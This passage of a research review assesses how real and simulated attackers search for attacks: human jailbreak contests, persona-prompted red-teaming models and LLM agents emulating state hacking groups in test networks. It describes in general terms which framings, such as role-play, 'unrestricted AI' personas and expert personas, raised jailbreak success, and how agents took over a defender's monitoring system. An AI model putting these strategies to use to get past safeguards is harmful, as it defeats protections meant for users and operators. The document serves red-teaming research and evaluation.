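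Researchers can use contests to count how often people try each kind of attack. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students in Rome attack a small Italian language model for two hours each. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. About 51 per cent of the conversations involved impersonation or fiction, 46 per cent gave the model conflicting goals, 18 per cent used persuasion and 10 per cent disguised the wording. A conversation could count towards more than one of these categories. In 8 per cent, the students used no recognisable technique and asked directly.

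Role-play also led in the Korean study, at 45 per cent of attempts. This is weak evidence that people everywhere attack chatbots in much the same way, because the two studies define their categories differently and the Korean participants had a card recommending role-play. The date may matter more than the country. Crowdworkers in 2022 apparently didn't think of role-play at all. By the time of the Rome contest, prompts asking a model to pretend to be an AI without restrictions had become well known, and they made up 240 of the students' 331 uses of role-play. Two groups may therefore attack alike because they have read the same web pages, and a model trained on those pages would appear to simulate both accurately.

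The task also has a large effect on what people try. Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples from four collections of conversations into 20 themes. The collections were STAR, the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues gathered, a public contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, and conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. The total variation distance between any two collections, calculated from the published counts, is between 0.55 and 0.70, so more than half of one collection would have to change theme to match another.

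These distances are very large, but they can't be attributed to differences between kinds of people, because the groups were also doing different things. STAR's attackers were often told to target race and gender, and their conversations clustered there. At DEF CON, people often went after passwords and personal data. Among the flagged conversations, 30 per cent concerned advice and recommendations and 13 per cent software or images, and many of those users were probably not attacking anything. Two groups that search identically could easily differ this much if they were given different tasks.

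The published attack strategies may also come from a narrow set of people. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reported working on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, and the students in Rome were taking a course on AI and robotics. People from other backgrounds, such as retired dock workers, could use strategies that no existing coding scheme covers.

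### Countries and languages

Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) made a much better comparison in *Going PLACES* by keeping the task nearly constant across four places. Students at universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab attacked text-to-image models. Each student typed a prompt, looked at 12 images and submitted any that seemed harmful, with labels for the kind of attack, the kind of harm and the identity it targeted. At least 524 people submitted 26,139 prompt-image pairs. Kano is in the Hausa-speaking north of Nigeria, so this is one of the few studies with data on a community in the developer's table.

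Three of the four places had broadly similar mixes of attacks and harms. The fourth, Kano, had more use of sensitive terms, more hate and harassment, and more targeting of race and ethnicity. The two Indian groups produced relatively more content about religion. Some prompts depended on facts that an outsider would be unlikely to know, such as a Ghanaian taboo on fishing on Tuesdays.

Part of Kano's difference may come from how the study was run. The universities in Ghana and Nigeria paid students for each prompt, while those in India paid a fixed amount with weekly quotas. Pay can't be the whole explanation, because Ghana had the same arrangement as Nigeria without the same results. The students also labelled their own attacks, and local supervisors checked them. Students wrote a comment when they chose "Other" as a label, and only 0.3 per cent of the Nigerian submissions included one, compared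 with 15 to 21.5 per cent elsewhere. So the Nigerian group filled in the form differently, and some of the apparent difference in attacks could be a difference in labelling.

The study also offers a warning about stereotypes. Rastogi and colleagues counted how many prompts contained anything specific to a culture, such as a local dish or a ritual:

| Attackers | Prompts with a cultural reference |
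|---|---|
| Nigeria | 71% |
| Ghana | 56% |
| Karnataka | 55% |
| Punjab | 50% |
| Earlier online contest | 74% |

The organisers had encouraged the students to draw on their surroundings and experience, but half of the prompts from Punjab contained no cultural reference. A simulated Punjabi attacker who mentioned a festival or a temple every time would be a caricature. The online contest, whose entrants were mostly from North America, had the highest share of prompts with cultural references, though these were more often to art and less often to food, places and rituals. One prolific entrant wrote much of that contest's most distinctive material, so its high share may partly reflect that person's tastes.

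Students submitted only the images they considered harmful, so the collection leaves out failed attempts. It has evidence about which harms people aimed for and which kinds of attack succeeded, but not about what they did after a failure or when they stopped.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a contest on cultural bias in chatbots with experts from nine Asian countries. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) lists the three biases that each country's experts considered most important. India's were gender, religion and caste, while South Korea's were gender, geography and physical appearance. These lists are good evidence that people from different countries want to test for different harms, but weaker evidence about how they search, because the experts agreed on these priorities in workshops before they attacked the chatbots.

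IMDA also reports that 86.1 per cent of the 1,335 successful attacks at the in-person event needed only one message. The scoring system rewarded single-message attacks because the organisers wanted to turn them into automated tests, and the rules required participants to behave like ordinary users without bad intentions. The figure therefore doesn't show that Asian participants are impatient.

Language can change a log even when the attacker stays the same. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later contest on leaks of protected data. A participant working in English needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get the data out of an app, while one simple question in Khmer was enough. Someone who saw only the number of moves might conclude that Khmer speakers are less persistent or more skilful, when the difference lay in ρ, the app's replies. Comparing what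 people do after the same history avoids this mistake, because someone who succeeds at once gives no evidence of what they would do after a refusal.

### How large the differences are

Researchers have measured mostly modest differences between groups. In STAR, the success rates of members and outsiders differed by three to six percentage points, and chance could account for both gaps. In the four-place study, the share of prompts with a cultural reference varied by 21 points, and one place had a distinctive mix of successful attacks, which may partly reflect pay and labelling.

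None of these studies measured how groups differ in the later parts of a search. Kim and colleagues followed people from failure to success, but in only one group. Rastogi and colleagues compared groups but did not keep failed attempts. Weidinger and colleagues had whole conversations from more than one group and let attackers decide when to stop, but compared only how often the groups succeeded. Experiments with human intruders in computer networks, covered later, record longer sequences of moves, but against a different kind of target.

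This limits what anyone can claim for a simulation. A developer could compare simulated Hausa speakers with the students in Kano, at least on which harms they choose and how they attack image models. But if simulated deaf teenagers respond to refusals in a distinctive way, the developer can't claim that they reproduce a real difference, because none is known. A simulation whose twenty communities search alike isn't necessarily wrong, since three of the four real groups in the best comparison had broadly similar mixes of attacks. Models often exaggerate differences between groups, so the developer should be more suspicious of twenty very different styles of attack than of twenty similar ones.

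## Persona-prompted attackers of language models

Researchers built simulated attackers before they had good data on how real groups search. One example is PersonaTeaming, a method from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple that exists in two versions. Deng, Kim and colleagues tested it on one target model in *Persona Teaming* (2025). In 2026, Deng and colleagues tested it on six target models and added a study of practitioners.

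### From seed prompt to persona

PersonaTeaming starts from up to 150 seed prompts, which are requests for something harmful taken from the public collection HarmBench. An existing program, RainbowPlus, has a model rewrite each seed using a category of harm and a style of attack, such as misspelling or a historical setting. PersonaTeaming adds a description of a person and asks the model to rewrite the prompt to match how that person would think and communicate. GPT-4o does the rewriting and also judges the target's replies.

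The researchers wrote four personas by hand. The two expert red-teamers are a political strategist and a "historical revisionist", a Moscow historian who disputes Western accounts of the Cold War. The two everyday users are a stay-at-home mother in Texas and a yoga instructor in Pittsburgh. The expert descriptions focus on background, skills and motives, while the everyday ones focus on demographic details and daily life.

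The method can also generate personas as it goes:

1. A model reads the seed prompt and writes a new persona to suit it, either an expert or an everyday user.
2. GPT-4o scores the new persona against the seed from 0 to 1. It considers the persona's background, behaviour and relevant skills, and whether the persona offers an unusual angle.
3. GPT-4o scores the current persona against the same seed.
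4. The program keeps the persona with the higher score, or the new one if they tie.

The score is a model's rating of how well a persona suits a harmful request, not of whether the persona resembles a real person. If the seed were a request for help forging a prescription, an invented pharmacy clerk would probably score higher than a retired dock worker, although a dock worker with a bad back may have more reason to try it. The program also starts with a harm and invents someone to ask for it, whereas a real person's identity comes before their choice of request.

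The persona has little influence over the search beyond the framing and wording of a single message. The seed supplies the harm, and the program decides when to stop, which in the 2025 experiments was after 200 rounds of ten rewrites. The rewriting model receives the persona and the current prompt but not the target's replies, so it can't react to a refusal as that person would. Even if the framing and wording perfectly matched a real group's, the match would cover only how that group starts an attack.

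### Success and variety

The 2026 version reports averages over two GPT, two Gemini and two Qwen models:

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus without personas | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | 0.210 | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
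| Generated everyday users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

Variety here is 1 minus a measure of word overlap between prompts, so two prompts that use the same strategy in different words count as varied.

The historical revisionist raised the success rate by two thirds, while both of the hand-written everyday users lowered it slightly. The everyday users had done better in the 2025 version, in which GPT-4o wrote the attacks, replied to them as the target and judged the replies. In that version, RainbowPlus succeeded 11 per cent of the time by itself, 28 per cent with the historical revisionist and 13 per cent with either everyday user. The paper reported that every persona added to RainbowPlus improved on the baseline, which is no longer true of the averages over six targets. The everyday users' original two-point gain was also weak evidence. With 2,000 prompts per condition, it would be of borderline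 statistical significance if the prompts were independent, but many were rewrites of the same seeds.

The historical revisionist's advantage also depended on the target. It was 12 to 17 percentage points on the GPT and Qwen models but only 3 points on each Gemini model. The persona description was the same every time, so a success rate doesn't measure the persona alone.

Deng and colleagues' everyday personas probably made little difference to attack success, since most of the differences from the baseline were only a few points. They suggest that these personas work on smaller models and lower the average on more robust ones, but their results for individual models don't support this. Neither everyday persona beat the baseline on any of the three smaller models, while the mother persona beat it on GPT-4o and the larger Qwen model.

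### Motives, skills and numbers

The expert personas have stated motives and goals and succeed more often, so the researchers tentatively suggest that these details raise success. They think demographic details and everyday circumstances make attacks more varied, by supplying different settings and vocabulary, but not more likely to work.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate motives from skills. The political strategist's description includes a motive (a desire to shape policy), but it also lists skills in manipulation and spreading misinformation, which are close to instructions for attacking the model. The instructions for generating personas also differ, specifying experts who would be good at producing "harmful" variations of the seed but everyday users who would be good at producing "interesting" ones. Some of the gap in success between generated experts and generated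 users could come from this wording.

The link between demographic details and variety is also uncertain. The stay-at-home mother persona has many demographic details, but the prompts written with it were less varied than those written without a persona. Replacing fixed personas with newly generated ones raised variety by about 0.07 for both experts and everyday users, while using everyday users instead of experts raised it by only 0.03 to 0.04. Having many personas therefore seems to matter more than what kind of people they are.

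Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) separated personas from strategies more cleanly in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*. They started with an existing search method in which an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, a judge scores the target's replies, and the program keeps the ten best versions for further rewriting. They then added personas, each with its own search, and cards describing attack strategies.

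With a Llama model as the attacker, the full method raised success on 50 harmful goals from 58 to 97 per cent. Strategy cards without personas produced most of that gain, raising success by about 35 percentage points. Personas without strategy cards mainly increased the number of working prompts, by 1.42 per goal. These results fit the idea that personas add variety, but they suggest that the higher success rate comes from information about how to attack. The skills listed for PersonaTeaming's experts may therefore have mattered more than their motives.

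The full method also made more queries per goal. The number rose from 56 to 90 with Llama as the attacker, and from 37 to 169 with Granite, a smaller model. The number of working prompts per query rose to about 2.6 times its previous level for Llama but fell by more than half for Granite. A developer with a fixed budget might do better without personas if the attacker model is weak.

Unlike PersonaTeaming's personas, these simulated attackers can respond to failure, because the attacker model receives the scores of earlier versions. But by default the program gives each persona a random selection of strategies, and it uses the same rules for every persona to decide which prompts to keep and when to stop. If the simulated doctors used persuasion more than the simulated students, the random selection could be the reason.

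Morasso and colleagues found that the original method, which had no personas, relied heavily on role-play, while their own spread its successful attacks more evenly across strategies. This spread is useful for coverage, and so supports the novelty claim, but it isn't evidence of fidelity to human attackers. The Korean participants and the students in Rome also relied most on role-play or fiction, so the method without personas may have been closer to the human mix of strategies.

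### What the stay-at-home mother contributed

To see what personas added to the attacks, Deng and colleagues looked for words that were more characteristic of successful prompts than of unsuccessful ones. For the stay-at-home mother, they highlight "homemade" and "mom discreetly" as signs that the persona brought a distinctive perspective. The full list of ten terms gives a different impression:

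| Kind of term | Terms |
|---|---|
| About the past | prohibition, historical, 1920s, great depression, prohibition era, depression |
| Other | homemade, strategies, secretly, mom discreetly |

The persona is a 34-year-old mother of two who uses AI for meal planning and children's activities. Nothing in her description concerns the 1920s. A historical setting is one of the attack styles RainbowPlus already uses, and "historical" and "prohibition" also appear in the list for RainbowPlus without personas. Only "mom discreetly" clearly comes from her description. "Homemade" might, but it would also suit a prompt about Prohibition, when Americans made alcohol at home.

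Many of her successful attacks were therefore probably historical ones with a mother added. Someone sorting attacks by strategy would correctly group them with the baseline's historical attacks.

The list can't settle the question, because it compares successful prompts with failed ones from the same persona. If every prompt mentioned children, the word "children" wouldn't appear on the list. A better test would compare prompts written from the same seeds with and without the mother persona. The list probably describes only attacks on GPT-4o, since it is the same in both versions of the paper even though the later version added five targets.

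Some attacks made more use of the mother persona. In one that succeeded, she introduces herself as a concerned stay-at-home mom and asks for help arguing for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions. A real mother might ask for this, but she might not announce that she stays at home. Real attackers often leave their identity out, as the students in Punjab did in half of their prompts. Only a sample of prompts from real mothers could show whether they write this way.

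Deng and colleagues don't claim that persona-prompted models search for attacks the way the simulated groups would. In the 2025 version of their paper, they acknowledge that the method is "not designed to realistically emulate" what red-teamers with these identities would do, and they warn in both versions that the personas can be stereotypical. Where fidelity is crucial, they suggest asking human red-teamers for examples of strategies tied to their own backgrounds.

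The 2026 version gives another reason to use identities, which is to check whether a target stays safe when the same request comes in the style of a rural retiree or a non-native English speaker, for example. The researchers stress that the results shouldn't be used to rank groups as attackers, and they want reports to include the personas that failed as well as those that succeeded. This purpose is sensible but still requires some fidelity, because if the simulated retiree doesn't write like a real one, the test measures how the target responds to GPT-4o's idea of a retiree.

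### Practitioners and their own personas

For the 2026 version, Deng and colleagues also let 11 industry practitioners write personas and use them to generate attacks. Each participant first spent about ten minutes rewriting three seed prompts by hand. They then tried a tool based on fixed categories of harm and attack style, and finally worked with personas for about half an hour.

Ten of the 11 participants wrote a persona of themselves and could compare the model's attacks with what they would have done, which comes close to a test of individual fidelity. All the participants were surprised by attacks generated from their own personas and said they wouldn't have thought to go in those directions. One described some attacks as "not necessarily things I would do or say", but plausible and useful. Another thought most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group, as Wang and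 colleagues found for many identities in survey answers.

These reactions support the novelty claim but count against the fidelity claim, because a simulation that produces attacks the person it simulates would never have thought of has failed to imitate that person.

The evidence against fidelity is fairly weak, though. People can be wrong about what they would do, especially what they would do with more time. Their self-descriptions were also thin, often just a job and a few hobbies, which is too little for a model to infer how someone attacks. The study collected better evidence, because participants had attacked by hand before they saw any of the tools. The researchers could have checked whether each person's attacks were closer to those from their own persona than to those from other people's, but they don't report this comparison.

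Participants mentioned hobbies and background when they wrote about themselves in the first person. In the third person, they described other people's expertise and skills, sometimes including specific ways to manipulate a chatbot, and were more willing to make the content harmful. One participant invented a spy who knew three languages and had posed as an English teacher in Moscow.

This matters to the developer with seventeen missing communities, because someone would write all seventeen descriptions in the third person. The simulated dock workers could be more aggressive than real ones just because the writer was describing other people. The researchers think this distance may protect red-teamers from distress, but they recognise that it may also take attacks further from real experience.

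Much of the success in the study also seems to have come from the humans. Participants who edited the generated prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). The participant who wrote the most personas had no successes. These correlations are only suggestive, because there were only 11 participants and their time was limited, so writing personas left less time for editing. Participants broadly agreed that the tool shouldn't replace human red-teamers, though two saw it as a cheap alternative when none are available.

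### The effect of instructions

A persona prompt is also a set of instructions, and instructions affect attacks even when they contain no persona. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied in thirteen ways. They then took five sets of instructions written for human red-teamers, including those Ganguli and colleagues gave their crowdworkers. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds), each described at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions.

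The same attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them with the same program. The researchers aimed the attacks at five targets, making 22,500 in all, of which 20,812 gave usable results:

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Without or with examples | 14.4%, 21.7% |
| Without or with definitions of harm | 18.7%, 15.1% |
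| Harm named broadly, more narrowly or as a specific case | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |

The researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as a target, and found the same patterns.

Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied only the feature in the last row. They measured length after rewriting the instructions, and whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from. The seven-point difference for examples therefore comes from comparing a handful of texts that also differ in other ways. They acknowledge this, and the individual figures shouldn't be treated as general rules. But the study gives good reason to think that an attacker's success can change by several points even when its identity stays the same.

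Ordinary changes in instructions seem to affect attack success about as much as personas do, which makes the effect of a persona hard to isolate. Adding a persona also makes the instructions longer, and may add examples, skills or a narrower topic. In PersonaTeaming, hand-written personas of everyday users changed the average success rate by only one or two points, while expert personas raised it by six to ten. The study of instruction changes used different models and judges, so its figures aren't directly comparable with these.

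Suppose the developer describes Hausa speakers in 50 words and dock workers in 300, with two anecdotes about arguing with a foreman. If the simulated dock workers succeed more often, the extra length or the anecdotes could explain it. A fairer comparison would change only the identity, keeping the length, layout and number of examples the same, and would include a few control personas whose details shouldn't matter, such as people described by their star signs. If the star signs changed the attacks as much as the communities did, the developer couldn't attribute the differences to what the model knows about each community.

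A similar test outside red-teaming suggests that identity details may do little to make simulations more accurate. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), models simulated how particular people changed their opinions. Removing demographic and personality details from the personas had no consistent effect on how closely the models matched those people.

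Researchers can also mistake refusals caused by an attacker model's safety training for a trait of the persona. Feffer and colleagues had to turn off their attacker's reasoning because the model otherwise refused the task. Morasso and colleagues had to use a different model to adapt harmful goals to each persona because their first choice refused. If a model refuses to attack as a teenager but agrees to as a security consultant, the results will make teenagers look cautious.

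Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations are no substitute for research with human participants, which they hope to encourage. Their experiment had no human participants, so it can't show that people respond to the same changes in the same way. Language models can react to meaningless formatting that a person might not notice. People respond to incentives such as pay and prizes, the only one of the thirteen features that the researchers marked as not applicable to their simulation.

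### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare persona-prompted attackers of language models with human attackers from the same group. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose simulated end users often applied security rules too strictly or behaved in idealised ways. In one of the original human studies, people disclosed more when they had explicit control over their information, but some simulations showed the reverse. Li and colleagues think current simulations may be believable enough to help experts brainstorm possible failures, but advise caution about using them in place of people in adversarial tests.

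Comparing simulated attackers with people is practical, because researchers in neighbouring fields already make similar comparisons. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), 20 people read customer-service conversations without knowing whether the customer was a person or a model. They judged real customers to be human 80.0 per cent of the time, customers from the paper's persona method 80.4 per cent of the time, and customers from an ordinary simulator 46.5 per cent of the time. A similar test of attackers would be a good start, but passing it would only show that the attacks seemed human, not that they resembled those of a particular group, such as dock workers.

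Some of the human data for a closer comparison already exists. Kim and colleagues recorded attacks by Korean participants from a single group. Feffer and colleagues used that study's instructions as one of the five sets they started from, but they rewrote them for other harms and didn't compare the resulting attacks with those of the Korean participants. A researcher could give a model the original task, the same hint card and a persona based on each participant, then compare the model's strategies and its responses to refusals with that participant's. The test would also need a human comparison group, which the Korean study lacked.

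## Simulated threat groups in computer networks

Governments and security companies have publicly described hacking groups' methods for many years. So if language models learn how any group searches for attacks from their training text, this should be easiest to see with hacking groups.

### What the public record contains

A threat group is a set of real attackers whose methods public security reports describe. Analysts identify one by linking break-ins that look like the work of the same people, and they often use different names for it. APT28, which they attribute to Russian military intelligence, is also Fancy Bear, Sofacy and Forest Blizzard. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a skilled attacker, usually working for a state, that tries to stay in a network for a long time.)

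Reports describe a group by its tactics, techniques and procedures. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines tactics as an attacker's goals, techniques as the means of achieving them, and procedures as the detailed actions. For example, a group may want passwords (a tactic), get them by guessing (a technique), and guess with its own program and word list (a procedure).

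The standard reference is ATT&CK, a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE. Its main section lists 835 techniques under 14 tactics, along with 187 groups and 52 campaigns, according to *AutoSUT* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026). A campaign is a single operation, while a group's page combines the techniques and software that analysts have linked to the group over the years.

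A simulation that matches a group's page matches only what defenders noticed and published about the group. Suppose a group tries five ways into a company that fail and a sixth that works, and investigators find traces only of the sixth. The page will then omit the five failures, which would have shown how the group searches. The page may also combine techniques that the group never used in the same attack.

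### Five profiles, one attacker

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the first study to give a model the profiles of threat groups and measure how closely its attacks matched the documented ones. The groups were APT28 and Sandworm (APT44) from Russian military intelligence, APT29 from Russian foreign intelligence, APT41 from China, and Lazarus Group from North Korea. The researchers turned each group's ATT&CK page into a prompt of 3,000 to 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) describing the group's identity, habits and preferred techniques, with example commands.

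The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. It attacked two simulated networks, one belonging to a technology company and the other joining a hospital to a government agency. Within each network, it had the same tools and the same message from the operator, so only the profile changed. A second model defended the network and had 30 minutes to prepare. The researchers ran every combination of profile and network with two different defenders, for a total of 20 runs, each lasting up to about five and a half hours.

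The attackers broke into the company network in all ten runs. All ten runs in the other network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, mainly because barriers between parts of the network kept the attackers at its edge. The outcome therefore depended on the network, whichever group the model was simulating.

After each run, the same model read the logs and labelled the techniques, and a human supervisor checked its report. The researchers then calculated precision:

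precision = techniques used that are on the group's page ÷ all techniques used

These are the results for the company network, where the counts of techniques apparently combine each profile's two runs:

| Profile | Techniques used | On the group's page | Precision | Machines taken over, by defender (Opus 4.6, smaller model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% | 3, 6 |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% | 6, 12 |
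| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% | 4, 11 |
| Sandworm | 42 | 25 | 60% | 2, 10 |
| Lazarus Group | 38 | 21 | 55% | 8, 10 |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that an analyst could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. But precision doesn't measure what an agent leaves out. An agent that used only one technique would score 100 per cent if that technique were documented. Coverage, the share of the documented techniques that an agent used, was only 4 to 34 per cent, even though the researchers had excluded techniques that their networks couldn't support. Discussing coverage, they write that the attacks "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles".

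None of the agents wrote their own malware or covered their tracks as the real groups do. The APT29 prompt described a group that hides for months or years, yet in one run its agent set off an alarm by guessing passwords. The Sandworm prompt called the group the most destructive state attacker ever, but its agents used none of the destructive techniques on its list.

Some of this comes from the experiment itself. Each run lasted hours. A real group's strategy depends on its goals, but the operator gave all five simulated groups the same goal of spreading through the network and taking over machines.

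### Where the profiles converged

Balassone and colleagues report that every run began with scanning the network, listing the services on it and guessing passwords, although their complete list of techniques for one run omits network scanning. In eight of the ten company runs, the agents also took over the defender's monitoring system and used it to control other machines, a technique that appears in none of the five profiles.

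The researchers attribute the convergence to the agents' shared model and tools, and to every agent starting with little knowledge of the network. But the monitoring system had preset passwords, and any human attacker who found them might well have used them too. Without human attackers in the same network, nobody can tell how much of the convergence comes from the model and how much from the passwords.

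The agents also shared about 2,500 tokens of instructions on how to plan, how to react to results and which kinds of method to try first. These choices make up an attacker's policy in an adversarial search, so the researchers had written part of the policy themselves and given it to all five groups.

The profiles differed more in the later stages, where the paper picks out a characteristic behaviour for three of the groups. However, its own results show each of these behaviours under other profiles too:

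| Behaviour | Group the paper links it to | Other profiles that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in with stolen password hashes (scrambled passwords) | APT28 | APT41, Sandworm, Lazarus Group |
| Copying password data from the network's central directory | APT29 | Sandworm |
| Altering a login component to capture passwords | APT41 | APT28 |

The groups may still have differed in how often they did these things. But the researchers ran each combination of profile, network and defender only once, so a difference between two profiles could be due to chance.

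This is weak evidence that a profile conveys a group's strategy. The experiment shows that a model can use many of the techniques on a list, but the researchers took that list from the same ATT&CK page they used for scoring. Precision therefore partly measures whether the model followed its instructions. Using techniques that many groups share also raises precision. For example, about twenty of the techniques the paper records for the APT28 agents are also on its list for APT29.

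The researchers could check this by running the model without a profile and scoring every run against all five pages. If the APT28 agents matched the Lazarus page as well as their own, a precision of 71 per cent would not be evidence of behaviour particular to APT28. The researchers report a preliminary test with different agent software, in which the APT28 and APT29 agents again scored between 55 and 80 per cent. This suggests the scores don't depend entirely on one program, but it doesn't replace the missing controls.

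### A fidelity score without real people

The Persona Fidelity Index has a similar circularity. Asadi, Appiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Building Behavioral Testbeds for Security and Privacy*, propose it for simulated attackers, ordinary users and security staff. Each persona has traits scored from 1 to 5, such as risk tolerance. A model acts as the persona in a security scenario, and a model then grades how strongly its actions displayed each trait. If C is the list of intended scores and S the list of graded ones, the index is their cosine similarity:

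PFI = (C · S) ÷ (|C| × |S|)

The calculation uses no data from real people, so a simulated dock worker could get a perfect score by displaying traits that real dock workers don't have, as long as those traits were in the description.

Another problem with the formula is that cosine similarity compares the proportions between scores and ignores their size. If a persona should score 1 on every trait but its actions earn 5 on every trait, the index is 1, which is meant to indicate a perfect match. The index also can't reach 0, its value for complete disparity, because every trait scores at least 1.

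Asadi and colleagues describe the project as ongoing. They collected 128 personas from the security literature and planned to test them with three models, but the paper reports only a demonstration with three personas and one model. The demonstration shows that their software can calculate the index, but it doesn't test whether a high score means that a simulation behaves like the people it represents.

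### What threat reports leave out

Someone who turns a threat report into a simulated attack has to supply much of the attack themselves. Ferraz, Sonaglio and colleagues (2025), in *The Procedural Semantics Gap in ATT&CK-in-STIX*, studied the machine-readable version of ATT&CK, which records the techniques analysts observed but generally not their order, what each step depended on, or what access the attacker needed. Several quite different attacks can therefore fit the same entry.

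Only 43 per cent of the techniques appear in any recorded campaign. When the researchers grouped campaigns by technique, the clusters overlapped, with a silhouette score of at most 0.05. The campaigns' sequences overlapped about as much as those of randomised campaigns. Campaigns by the same threat group often differed a great deal.

Real groups may still have habitual sequences. ATT&CK doesn't record order, so Ferraz and colleagues had to arrange each campaign's techniques in the standard order of tactics. Their method therefore couldn't detect a group's habit of using two techniques in an unusual order. The result shows that neither a reader nor a model can recover such habits from ATT&CK alone.

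The reports also contain little information about the networks that groups attacked. Barbieri and colleagues found that 97.6 per cent of the software entries in ATT&CK's main section had no version information. They found a specific vulnerability for only 9.6 per cent of campaigns, even when they searched the written descriptions as well. They then built several different test systems that all fitted the same record. Attackers adapt to what they find, so a simulation in the wrong network could misrepresent a group even if the model imitated the group perfectly.

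ATT&CK does have some information that distinguishes groups. Ferraz and colleagues cite an earlier study by Saha and colleagues, which found that techniques alone rarely identify a group and that its software is often a better clue. Barbieri and colleagues similarly found that, among groups with at least two recorded pieces of software, no two had nearly the same list of software and vulnerabilities. The agents in *Synthetic APTs* all used the same general toolkit and wrote no malware of their own, so they lacked one of the best clues for telling real groups apart.

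More detailed reports solve only part of the problem. Choi and colleagues gave models 11 incident reports from South Korea's internet security agency. The reports averaged 41.5 pages and included commands and file paths. In the attack plans from the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 74 per cent of the techniques came from the report, and the plans covered 52 per cent of the report's techniques.

When a command failed, Choi and colleagues' program sorted the error into one of four types and had the model try to repair the command up to three times. This raised the share of commands that worked by 15 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Repairing commands this way is sensible for building a working test of a company's defences, but the researchers' repair rules replaced the group's own response to failure, which is a large part of how a group searches.

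### How skilled people attack a network

Experiments with human attackers can record the failures and changes of plan that threat reports omit. The largest public set of such recordings comes from GAMBiT, a project funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The project aims to help defenders exploit attackers' psychological biases.

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes how skilled participants attacked a simulated company network of about 40 virtual machines. Each worked alone for two eight-hour days, trying to get into the network and steal files. The researchers recorded keystrokes, commands and network traffic, gave personality and decision-making tests, and had participants keep notes and file hourly reports. A researcher could use these records to work out what people tried first and what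 they did after a failure, but not when they would have chosen to stop.

In two of the three rounds, the researchers planted cues meant to provoke particular biases. To provoke base-rate neglect, they gave some accounts names that suggested administrator rights, which people might trust without checking how likely the names were to be accurate. To provoke loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, they left a note with login details that offered quick access but a higher risk of detection.

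A separate paper, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports the results. Of the 61 participants, 41 encountered the cues and 20 were in a control group without them. Most participants got no further than the second of 12 stages. The control group tended to get further, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495).

The evidence that the cues diverted people is stronger. In the control group, 67.8 per cent of commands went to machines on the one workable route through the network, compared with 49.5 per cent in the later of the two rounds with cues (p = 0.003). The note with login details had a particularly large effect, but the misleading account names didn't clearly change how often people used those accounts.

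The evidence that biases caused the diversion is weaker, because a perfectly rational attacker might also spend time investigating a planted note. The rounds took place in different months, and the researchers measured many outcomes, so results close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05 should carry little weight.

Two smaller studies looked for particular biases. One of them, *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (Hans, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), used notes from a two-day exercise in the same research programme. The researchers had GPT-4o identify each time a participant took steps to keep access to a machine, and treated frequent steps as a sign of loss aversion. Participants who said they were less willing to take risks took more of these steps (p = 0.045), but the statistical model as a whole was not significant (p = 0.133).

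The paper reports 17 participants, although its statistics imply 19, and either number is small. Keeping access is also normal professional practice, so it need not reflect a fear of loss. The variation between participants may be more useful, since each took between 6 and 27 such steps. A simulation in which every attacker took the average of about 14 would hide most of that variation.

In *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025) studied ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. An attacker with this bias might target a familiar program instead of a custom-built one that could be easier to break. The researchers applied two computer models of bias to 1,583 observations of 29 GAMBiT participants. The average estimated probability was 0.44 for loss aversion and 0.21 for ambiguity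 aversion.

They conclude that loss aversion explains more of the behaviour, but they hadn't calibrated either model, so a higher estimate doesn't show that the bias is stronger. They also suggest that ambiguity aversion might be stronger if participants faced a real penalty for getting caught, as criminals do.

GAMBiT's participants don't represent any threat group, so their behaviour can't show whether a simulated Lazarus Group is accurate. But researchers could use the recordings to test whether a model simulates skilled human attackers in general. A faithful simulation should follow the same false leads about as often as people do, and its attackers should differ from one another as much as human attackers do.

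### People and agents on the same tasks

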